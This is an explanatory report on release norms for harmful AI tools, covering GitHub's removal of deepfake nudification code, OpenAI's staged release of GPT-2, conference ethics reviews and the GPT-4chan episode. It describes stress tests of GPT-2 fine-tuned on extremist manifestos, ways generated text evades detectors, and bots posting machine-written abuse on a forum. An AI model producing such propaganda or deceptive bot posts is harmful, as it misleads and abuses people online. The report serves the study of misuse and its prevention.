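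On 13 November 2024, nearly six months later, DeepFaceLab's owner archived the repository, according to a notice on its page, which gives no reason. Archiving made the project read-only, so its developers can't update it there, but anyone can still copy and use the code, as Ars Technica (2025) noted the following May.

NCOSE's *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* instead lists DeepFaceLab among the repositories that GitHub removed under the new rule. GitHub may have disabled the project for a time, since it sometimes restores repositories after their owners remove the offending content, but any removal wasn't permanent. It is more certain that GitHub demanded the removal of links and that the owner later froze the project himself. His earlier complaints suggest a motive but don't prove it.

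Removing the repository might have achieved little by itself, because iperov distributed the finished Windows program through file-sharing services outside GitHub. The rule may have had a larger effect on his next project. He said in the thread that he had spent several years on an improved face-replacement method and had intended to publish it, but would now give it only to "VIP customers." He presented this as a loss to people who build detectors. If he kept his word, the restriction also denied a better tool to most of the people who would have used it for pornography.

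### What remained on GitHub

NCOSE counted 54 repositories for "nudification," or undressing people in photographs, in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024. It calls this a 20% increase, but the rise from 54 to 68 is 26%. NCOSE does not explain in its letter how the researchers searched or whether they counted unmodified copies. Both counts predate the 2024 rule and come from a period when, by NCOSE's account, GitHub was ignoring its reports, so they cannot show how removing repositories would affect the number of such projects.

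Ding and Suresh report that open models such as DeepNude, DeepFaceLab and faceswap support about 200 undressing programs that need no technical knowledge, and that more than 1,700 paid services make deepfakes to order. Their search for "deepfake" on GitHub returned 7,200 repositories. They write that most of these generate sexual or otherwise explicit content, but they rely on a 2023 NCOSE letter for this and did not classify the repositories themselves. The search would also return deepfake detectors and research code, so the count is a poor measure of abusive tools.

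More usefully, Ding and Suresh argue that many official recommendations assume a company runs the model and the user types a request, so the company can block certain words. An undressing program needs only a photograph, and its developer built it to do what the safeguard should prevent. This supports action against the program itself, as GitHub's rule provides. But they also warn that when a host takes down one repository, others appear just as quickly. They don't measure how quickly, or how many people use the replacements.

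GitHub's published figures don't show how many projects it removed under this rule. Tucker and colleagues say that after the rule took effect, GitHub took some projects down and let other developers edit theirs, but they give no numbers. GitHub's *Transparency Center* lists 30,371 disabled projects and 8,829 hidden accounts, but these totals do not separate undressing tools from other violations. The totals are probably for 2024, because the same page lists 456 claims that a project bypasses copyright protection, and TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports 645 such claims in 2025, a rise of 41%. GitHub's *Developer policy update* announced data for the whole of 2025, also without a figure for this rule.

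### Does removal multiply copies?

Opponents of removal often invoke the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people look for it. One Slashdot commenter said he had no interest in undressing software until GitHub banned it, and would now probably try a copy. Another claimed to have shared the deleted code on a decentralized network. These comments make the effect believable in individual cases, but they come from a programmers' forum and don't show how many people did the same.

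GitHub's removal of DeepNude repositories in 2019 cannot have caused the first wave of copies, because cracked and open versions had already spread by the time GitHub acted. They spread after Motherboard publicised the app and Alberto then withdrew it. His withdrawal might have caused the copying, since people who wanted the app could no longer buy it. Motherboard's report might also have caused it, even if he had kept selling the app.

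Publicity can also reduce harm. CJR's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019) credits Motherboard's original deepfakes reporting with helping to push Twitter and Reddit to act against non-consensual pornography. Without the article on DeepNude, Alberto might have kept selling it to a growing market.

The case for removal is that most people will not search very hard for another copy. A GitHub repository is easy to find and comes with instructions, bug fixes and other users, while a copy on a file-sharing network may contain malware and have no maintainer. Removal should therefore discourage a curious teenager more than a member of a dedicated forum. But the GitHub versions of DeepNude were already less convenient than the original app, and at least one had no user interface, so they did not serve the most casual users.

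Casual users now have the easier option of uploading a photograph to a website. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), ten leading undressing sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. The operator of such a site needs one working copy of a model and can keep it for years. Removing code from GitHub might deter some new operators and slow improvements, but it does not interrupt services already running.

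Closing a service interrupts its use, at least for a while. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reports that MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider dropped it and it lost data, which took its videos and forums offline. Ars Technica says many members had already gathered on Telegram, a messaging service. Neither outlet reports how many of the site's ordinary visitors followed them.

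The two claims about removal can both be true, because one is about the number of copies and the other is about the number of users. Suppose 1,000 people download a program from GitHub in a month. GitHub removes it, twenty copies appear, and each gets 20 downloads the next month. There are now twenty times as many repositories, but downloads have fallen by 60%. Neither NCOSE's counts of repositories nor Ding and Suresh's search could detect such a fall.

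To measure the effect of a removal, researchers would need daily downloads of the project and its copies, on GitHub and elsewhere, from several weeks before the removal to several months after. They could find renamed copies by comparing the code. They would also need the dates of press coverage and of any withdrawal by the developer, since DeepNude's history shows that these events can happen close together. Traffic to undressing websites would show whether people who could not find the code went there instead.

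A comparison group would help more than any of these figures alone. To help isolate the effect of attention, GitHub could compare projects it removed quietly with similar ones whose removal made the news. To measure the effect of removal itself, it could remove a batch of projects that break the rule in random order over a few weeks, using those still online for comparison. That would leave some abusive tools available slightly longer, though the delay would probably be shorter than the months that NCOSE says its reports went unanswered.

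## GPT-2: a language model released in four stages

In 2019 OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, tried to limit misuse of a language model before outsiders could download it, whereas GitHub had acted against programs that were already public. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and published only the smallest of four versions. It published the largest in November.

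OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It trained the model on text from 8 million web pages. To find pages that people thought worth reading, OpenAI followed links that had earned at least three points from Reddit users. Given a sentence or two, the largest version could continue for a page or more, though it sometimes changed the subject abruptly or wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable.

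The versions differed in their number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text.

| 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (124M) | A technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million (355M) | Samples from all four versions, part of the training text and a simple detector |
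| August | 774 million (774M) | A report on the experiment and a model contract for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion (1.5B) | A better detector and an updated report |

Early announcements call the three smaller versions 117M, 345M and 762M.

### OpenAI's reasons for each step

In February OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, so it withheld the training text, the training code and the weights of the larger models. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but expected its decision to limit how many groups published a copy early and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the plan an experiment and said it was not sure that the decision was right.

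In May OpenAI judged the 355M version riskier than the 124M version but much less risky than the full model. It also thought that many groups could already train a model similar to the 355M version, so there was less to gain by withholding it.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model of the full size. In OpenAI's report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write that the laboratory released the 774M version because it had seen little evidence of misuse, people had built useful things with the smaller versions, and talks with partners and other researchers had given it confidence. However, readers in an early survey had found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones, and OpenAI said such results made it more cautious.

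In November OpenAI released the largest version, citing the lack of strong evidence of misuse and the small difference in credibility between the output of the two largest versions. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 did less to prevent misuse than before. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give others a complete example of a staged release.

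### The partners' contract

OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research groups before publishing them. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked on fine-tuned versions. Each partner received the model under contract, a secure interface for producing text, or both.

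The contract allowed only internal, non-commercial research, for uses that OpenAI had approved for that partner. Partners could not pass the model to anyone else. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited.

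This gated access had much stronger conditions than a licence attached to a download, since OpenAI knew who had the model and could end the agreement. It also gave OpenAI some control over what its testers published. The Cornell team published early results in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Cornell's later survey and Middlebury's tests appeared as appendices to OpenAI's own report, which researchers from both institutions co-authored.

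The method was hard to extend to more people. Solaiman and colleagues describe long negotiations over each agreement and warn that every added partner makes a leak more likely. They suggest vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, as scientists do when they share genetic data.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain had each of the three largest versions of GPT-2 continue the opening of a real New York Times article 20 times, then showed people the three or four most readable results. Readers judged the 355M version's articles credible about 66% of the time. They judged the two largest versions' articles credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to the real article's.

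That procedure reflects how a propagandist might work by discarding bad attempts. Someone who wants thousands of articles can't read them all, so Kreps and McCain ran a second survey without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, all starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed advertisements and other stray text.

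For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a credibility score from 1 to 10.

The average was 6.07 for the 355M version, 6.72 for the 774M version and 6.91 for the full model. The 355M version scored significantly lower than the other two. The gap of 0.19 between the two largest, about 0.06 points on each four-point question, was not statistically significant.

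The gap was not statistically significant among 400 people, but it could still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. The full model also received more perfect marks, from 19 of its 200 readers compared with 14 for the 774M version. A propagandist who picks the best stories would care more about those marks than about the average.

The second survey used a single news event, and Kreps and McCain report no score from it for a genuine article. They also tested the versions one after another, so the news or the mix of respondents might have changed in between. Respondents often excused factual errors because a story seemed plausible. Some called their story fake news, but none said a machine had written it. The survey did not test whether respondents would share the story or change their minds because of it.

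OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. But the much larger gain, 0.65 points, was between the 355M and 774M versions. Kreps and McCain's first survey had already suggested the same pattern. Their write-up of the second, more careful survey dates from October, two months after the 774M version became public, which was too late to inform the release to which it was most relevant.

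### Training the model on extremist writing

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury tested whether an extremist group could make propaganda with GPT-2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four collections: manifestos by white-supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist texts, and Marxist-Leninist texts.

The researchers prompted each copy with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They used the last sentence of its answer as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four passages. They made about 50 such texts with each copy, compared the most distinctive words, and used a program to sort the texts by topic.

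The texts mostly fell into groups that matched the four ideologies, with some lapses. For example, one text from the white-supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines, probably because a manifesto in its training material had set out such arguments to refute them.

So fine-tuning could give GPT-2 a movement's vocabulary and themes. The Middlebury team had not yet tested whether readers could tell the generated texts from real propaganda, and it did not test whether the texts would win over recruits. It also did not compare using the model with copying existing propaganda, so the marginal risk is unknown. OpenAI took this kind of test much further before it published gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025.

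The team also ran a small sample of texts through a public detector based on Grover, the fake news generator described earlier. The detector recognised far fewer texts from the fine-tuned copies than from ordinary GPT-2, but it almost never mistook human writing for generated text. The researchers argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of a network's posts, experts would have reason to suspect a language model. But if the detector also flagged one percent of human posts, a network of human writers would look much the same, and the sample was too small to rule that out.

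### Detection and the choice of words

At each step a language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and a sampling method decides which word to use. OpenAI tested detectors against three methods:

- Unrestricted sampling draws from all the words according to their probabilities, so it occasionally picks an odd one.
- Top-K sampling draws only from a fixed number of the likeliest words, 40 in these tests.
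- Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. The set is small when the next word is obvious and large when it is not.

OpenAI's simplest detector counted words and pairs of words. Half of its test passages were written by people and half by GPT-2, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. When GPT-2's text was sampled without restriction, the detector was 88% accurate for the 124M version but only 74% for the full model. With Top-K sampling, it was 97% accurate for the 124M version and 93% for the full model.

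The best detector used RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. OpenAI fine-tuned it on examples of human and GPT-2 writing, and it was about 95% accurate on the full model's text. Accuracy depended heavily on how the GPT-2 examples were sampled. When trained on the full model's Top-K text, the detector was 99% accurate on more Top-K text but no better than guessing on text sampled without restrictions. When trained on nucleus samples, it was 94% to 97% accurate for all three sampling methods. These figures are for passages of roughly 350 words, and accuracy dropped below about 90% for passages shorter than 70 words.

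Even 95% accuracy is too low for a large platform to act on automatically. Suppose a platform has a million posts, 1% of them synthetic, and the detector misclassifies 5% of both synthetic and human posts. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with metadata such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an IP address.

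Solaiman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which people found Top-K text the hardest to recognise, but software detected it relatively easily. A forger who chose the method that best fooled readers would have been easier for software to catch. But OpenAI published its detector, so a forger could test each text on it before using it.

### What OpenAI could see of misuse

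OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, mostly in the weeks after the February announcement, and attributed this to the press coverage. The discussion had declined by May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. People later discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no code or instructions for doing so.

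The report's phrase "minimal evidence of planned misuse" fairly describes what OpenAI could observe. Solaiman and colleagues divide potential abusers into people with few skills, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. OpenAI could learn about the first two groups from public forums, but intelligence services and organised criminals don't usually announce their plans there, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to following them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

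OpenAI's monitoring would also miss misuse that passed as human writing, such as product reviews a spammer had generated with GPT-2, unless someone discussed the scheme or recognised the text. Until November the public could misuse only the smaller versions, so OpenAI could learn little about the full model from the absence of incidents. When OpenAI made its last decision, the 774M version had been public for less than three months.

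OpenAI expected the danger to grow once someone offered an easy way to produce text in bulk, and compared this to the app that had made deepfakes easy to create. Talk to Transformer, a website that let anyone try the smaller versions of GPT-2, had already opened in May.

### Two attempts to rebuild the model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google lent him the expensive computers through a research programme. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

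He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI staff and other researchers. He had come to think that, even if this model was not truly dangerous, researchers needed to get into the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before someone built one that was.

By then he also knew that his copy was poor. His *Addendum* compares the two models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model 109.5. He thought it probably wrote worse text than the 124M version that OpenAI had released in February. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would have undermined his argument.

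Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in August, shortly after the 774M release. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues report that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's public code and rebuilt the training text from links that Reddit users had approved. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google supplied it. The students put the weights online along with a page where anyone could generate text.

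The Brown students who replicated GPT-2 argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, and that it wasn't. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, records the replica as proof that a skilled abuser with enough computing power could have done the same. That is right, but most of the people OpenAI saw discussing misuse had neither the skill nor the $50,000 needed to replicate the model. The students removed both obstacles by publishing the weights.

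OpenWebText, the Brown graduate students' reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, remained in use after the dispute over the model's release. Many later researchers used it because OpenAI had withheld the original. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports close to 500,000 downloads a month.

### Grover and the case for publishing generators

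The students also borrowed the Grover team's argument that publishing a generator helps defenders. The team, led by Rowan Zellers, had found that its largest generator could detect articles generated by Grover models with 92% accuracy.

OpenAI replied that a release also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. Its detection results further weakened the argument for release. RoBERTa, which isn't built to generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity did. Defenders therefore needed samples to train on more than they needed the generator, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples in May for each model version and sampling method in the dataset.

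Samples from the original model are less useful for building detectors once an abuser has fine-tuned a copy. A simple OpenAI detector that was 83% to 85% accurate on Top-K text fell to 76% when the generator had been fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Defenders need the weights to prepare for such changes by fine-tuning the model themselves. This is a good reason to give the weights to people who build detectors, but it doesn't require a public release. Grover's developers had at first shared their larger versions with researchers while withholding them from the public.

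*Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019) suggests that in such cases outsiders study the code of a smaller model and reviewers vote on whether its developers should publish the weights. This would take the decision away from the developers, who have an interest in it. But reviewers might learn little from a small model about abilities that appear only in a larger one.

### How much time the delay gained

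The answer depends on what counts as comparable to the full GPT-2. All the periods below start with the February announcement.

| A comparable model must ... | First public example | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| be the same model | OpenAI's own release in November | Nearly nine months |
| have the same size and predict text about as well | The Brown replica in August | About six months |
| produce stories that readers find about as credible | The 774M version in August | About six months |
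| convince most readers after a person picks the best samples | The 355M version in May | Under three months |

The strictest definition has little practical use, because a forger can work with anyone's weights. The loosest definition suits a small propaganda team with an editor. For someone who wants to generate text automatically in large quantities, the best estimate of the delay is six months. That estimate depends little on the quality of the Brown replica, whose creators claimed similar perplexity on most tests but had no independent check. Even if their replica had been as poor as Leahy's, OpenAI would still have released a nearly equal model in the same month.

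The delay hindered only people who needed to download the model, and it made almost no difference to a government that could train its own. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, and a full-sized copy stayed off the internet largely because they chose not to release theirs. Some openly followed OpenAI's example. The company Hugging Face withheld some of its own models, and the start-up AI21 published only a 345M version of its text generator.

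OpenAI's announcement may also have shortened the delay, since the Brown students set out to copy the model because OpenAI was withholding it. If OpenAI had said nothing, the students would have had no reason to hurry, but there would also have been no public discussion, which was one of the purposes of the delay.

OpenAI and its partners used the months to run the surveys, the extremism tests and the detection research. OpenAI also spoke with companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and began a project on publication rules with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body that later issued its own recommendations. The delay produced knowledge and some tools, but Solaiman and colleagues do not report that any platform installed a new defence in time for the full release, and there is no sign yet that the public was better protected.

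### The dispute over withholding

Many commentators called the February announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had written in its charter nearly a year earlier that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, so the policy predated GPT-2. But OpenAI also wanted attention, because it hoped to start a debate. Its motives are hard to establish from outside. Its own monitoring suggests that the press coverage prompted people on disreputable forums to discuss how to misuse the model.

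Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, gave the most detailed argument for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that restricting access may be the only defence against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know what is possible. He therefore wanted as many people as possible to see what GPT-2 could do.

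The comparison with Photoshop addresses only part of what OpenAI feared. Knowing about Photoshop helps people doubt a strange photograph, but a flood of abusive messages can drive someone off a website even if they know about GPT-2. Even for false news, the public needs only to know that synthetic text exists, which OpenAI's announcement had already made clear, and doesn't need the weights. Zhang's stronger argument was that the published samples were still too incoherent for direct misuse. The Gradient's reply to his article, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, challenged the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

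Zhang also objected on behalf of researchers, who rely on open code to check and extend one another's work. He proposed that OpenAI at least commit to a publication date. OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months, and in August it still said that findings from a partner, or misuse of the 774M version, could change its plans. A fixed date would have let researchers plan, but OpenAI could not have based its decision on evidence gathered in the meantime.

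OpenAI accepted part of the complaint about exclusion. Its report says that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with little computing power, and OpenAI published the contract to help other laboratories set up partnerships. Outsiders could study and build on the smaller versions throughout. But for most of 2019, only OpenAI's staff, its partners and groups able to train a copy could study the full model's biases. Gokaslan and colleagues say they tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions but could not reach them.

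The staged release can't show what an immediate release would have done. The lack of visible misuse is what one would expect if staging had worked, but also if GPT-2 had been too unreliable for abusers to bother with, or if they had used it and nobody noticed. fast.ai's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), written the day after the announcement, already made a case for release while leaving open whether OpenAI should have published the model.

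Solaiman and colleagues write that nobody yet knew how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths, which limited comparisons with other large language models of 2019, such as CTRL from the software company Salesforce. OpenAI's replies on this issue were mostly admissions that it could not be aware of every threat and that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult.

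### GPT-2 five years on

The credibility scores and detection rates apply only to GPT-2 and the detectors of 2019, not to current models. Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to become harder as models grew.

Cost can quickly stop being a barrier to rebuilding a model, as happened with the smaller versions of GPT-2. In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that a project by Andrej Karpathy, another programmer, could train the 124M version from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024). OpenAI had considered that version safe from the start, so the price doesn't show what the full model would have cost.

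A few days later Willison quoted a reflection on GPT-2 by Jack Clark, a co-author of OpenAI's report. Clark still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI systems more systematically. But he now saw a big problem with justifying policies by imagined future risks, whose severity is hard to predict. He was especially wary of giving governments new powers on that basis, because governments rarely give powers back.

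## Rules from conferences and industry bodies, and the response to GPT-4chan

OpenAI alone decided how to publish GPT-2, but a conference can ask thousands of researchers to consider how they publish their work, because they want their papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, including its possible benefits and harms to society.

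### The impact statements of 2020

Authors wrote the section when they submitted the paper, after they had finished the research and when they might already have put their code online. The section did not count towards the page limit. Authors could write that a discussion was not applicable, and nobody set a minimum standard for those who wrote more.

Technical reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and ethics advisers examined it if it was otherwise strong. The advisers examined 13 of the more than 9,400 papers NeurIPS received that year. The program chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more fully or removing a dataset.

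For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and judged the 361 shorter statements by hand. About 10% of papers had opted out, with rates ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long.

Authors used words like "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and words like "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this measure crude, since an author may mention healthcare as a benefit without calling it one. But the result is consistent with an earlier study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read a sample of 300 statements and found that some authors left out harms or said there were none. Bias came up in 24% of that sample and privacy in 19%.

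Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. It was the best example of compliance, but the rule may have had little effect on it, because OpenAI had done similar work on GPT-2 before any conference asked for it.

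Both studies analysed what authors wrote, so they can't show whether writing a statement led anyone to withhold code or weights. They also covered only accepted papers. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year was too short to judge the requirement, especially as authors had received little guidance.

### A checklist that accepts "no"

NeurIPS dropped the separate section after that year. The programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Authors now had to complete a checklist by answering "yes", "no" or "n/a" to each question. One question was whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, such as disinformation or surveillance. The chairs preferred a "yes" but said that a "no" was not a ground for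 rejection. Any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

The same approach was still in use in 2025. *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on an unrelated topic, reproduces that year's NeurIPS checklist in its appendix. NeurIPS would reject a paper without review if the checklist was missing, but answering "no" or "n/a" was generally not a reason for rejection. Authors therefore had to answer the questions, but they didn't have to withhold anything or add a safeguard.

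Other conferences copied the idea. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main natural language processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the one from NeurIPS. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), a study of EMNLP papers, measures compliance by how often authors answer "yes". These answers are easy to count, but an author can tick "yes" after writing one vague sentence about misuse.

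*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reports that AI music researchers often wrote no ethics statement, or wrote one that did not engage with the consequences of their work. It criticises the NeurIPS checklist for being long and tedious and for not reaching a paper's readers. NeurIPS now publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper, but it comes after the references, where few readers are likely to look.

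Computer security conferences are stricter. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares the 2026 rules of six of them, and all six can reject a paper that doesn't comply. USENIX Security, for instance, requires a titled ethics section that weighs benefits against harms and describes mitigations. But none of the six requires every paper to discuss misuse, which is the question that matters most for releasing a generative model. Two of them encourage it or ask for it in certain cases.

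### Ethics review depends on who raises a flag

NeurIPS kept its ethics review alongside the checklist and extended it in 2021 to every flagged paper, whether or not it was likely to be accepted. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Eight papers received conditional acceptances on ethical grounds, and all eight eventually appeared. The chairs rejected one other paper. The chairs described the process as educational, and ethics reviewers usually asked authors only to add a discussion of the problem to the paper.

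In some cases the ethics reviewers went further and recommended restricting the distribution of data or code. These recommendations are a release norm in the full sense because they affect what outsiders can obtain. Bengio and colleagues do not say how often this happened or whether the papers' authors complied.

Whether a paper received this scrutiny depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment on consistency, NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. If one committee flagged a paper, there was about a 13% chance that the other did too. The specialist ethics reviewers also disagreed on whether there was an ethical issue in about a quarter of the papers that two of them examined.

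Reviewers also failed to flag papers on generating faces and voices, which the chairs found late in the process by searching for keywords. These papers were the most relevant to synthetic media, but a reviewer who judged them only as technical work had no particular reason to flag them.

Reviewers flagged more papers in later years, but not necessarily because more papers had problems. In 2022 they flagged 419 papers in the main track, 103 of which had no apparent ethical issue, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* by Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022). They flagged 81 in the smaller datasets track, 31 of which had confirmed issues. The ethics chairs thought four of those were serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023).

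The way a conference asks reviewers about ethics may also affect how many papers they refer. NAACL, a language-processing conference, gave its reviewers a set of ethics questions to consider for each paper and asked them to explain each flag briefly. NAACL (2021) reports that they referred 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8%, nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year. Language papers may raise more ethical issues, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

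NeurIPS still runs ethics reviews, but outsiders can learn little from individual decisions. Chen and Hyland (2025), who co-chaired the 2025 ethics review, write that NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers and lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. This protects authors from unfair suspicion, but it also makes it harder for a developer with a similar model to look up what reviewers asked for previously. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) asked for volunteers to review up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July.

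Conference rules may have more effect through the institutions that copy them. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. An employer or university can review a project before the work starts, when the plan is still easy to change.

### Advice for developers

In 2021, the Partnership on AI, the industry and research body that worked with OpenAI on publication rules, recommended that researchers describe possible harms in their papers and that research leaders consider those harms earlier in a project. It also recommended that conferences assess a paper's risks separately from its technical quality. The recommendations were voluntary, and the Partnership had no penalty for ignoring them.

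In 2023 the Partnership on AI issued *Deployment Guidance* for companies that release foundation models, which are large models that other people can adapt to many tasks. The guidance, also voluntary, recommends practices based on the type of model and release. For the most advanced models, the 2023 guidance advised starting with staged or restricted access before considering an open release.

Three companies that sold access to language models had already published joint advice on 2 June 2022. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), written with Cohere and AI21 Labs, asks developers to publish and enforce rules against misuse such as spam and fraud. Suggested methods include limits on how fast customers can use a model, filters, approval of applications and monitoring for unusual activity. It also asks developers to test their models, document known weaknesses and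 share what they learn about misuse.

The companies based this advice on hosted access but hoped it would help with open releases too. Developers of open models can still follow the advice on testing and documentation, but not most of the advice on enforcement, because they can't monitor or cut off someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft praised the principles in statements published with them, but didn't promise in those statements to follow them. The text includes no penalty for companies that don't.

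### Stanford's proposed review board

Two weeks earlier, four Stanford researchers had proposed a standing body to work out norms case by case. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argue that developers shouldn't set their release policies independently, since one careless release could harm everyone, and that developers could save effort by sharing what they learn.

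The proposed board would handle requests from outside researchers for access to a model:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it thinks most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages. It explains the research, the type of access needed and how the researcher will manage ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review it. The board then recommends approval, rejection or a delay.
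4. The developer makes the final decision. It can overrule the board, but the public would know that it had.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

Norms would develop as decisions accumulated, much as case law does. Specific requests are easier to judge than release in general. For example, a researcher measuring bias may need only an API, while someone developing a new fine-tuning method needs the weights.

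The board was meant to be less inconvenient than arrangements like OpenAI's contracts with its GPT-2 partners, which took long negotiations. It would still have relied on developers to volunteer their models, so companies that wanted to share nothing and people who wanted to release everything publicly could both stay away. Liang and colleagues worried that a board dominated by developers would lack public trust, but that one without them might have little influence on what developers did.

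### GPT-4chan

The next test came within weeks from Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI research and was outside all these arrangements. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum full of racist and misogynistic abuse, and named the result GPT-4chan. He then used it to run bots that posted on the same board more than 30,000 times before he shut them off. By his own account, they wrote over 10% of the board's posts on one day.

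Kilcher published a video about what he had done and put the weights on Hugging Face, warning that the model was "quite vile". His bots had exposed forum users to machine-written abuse without their knowledge, but he could stop them at any time. Publishing the weights was a separate decision that let other people do the same, and he could not undo it.

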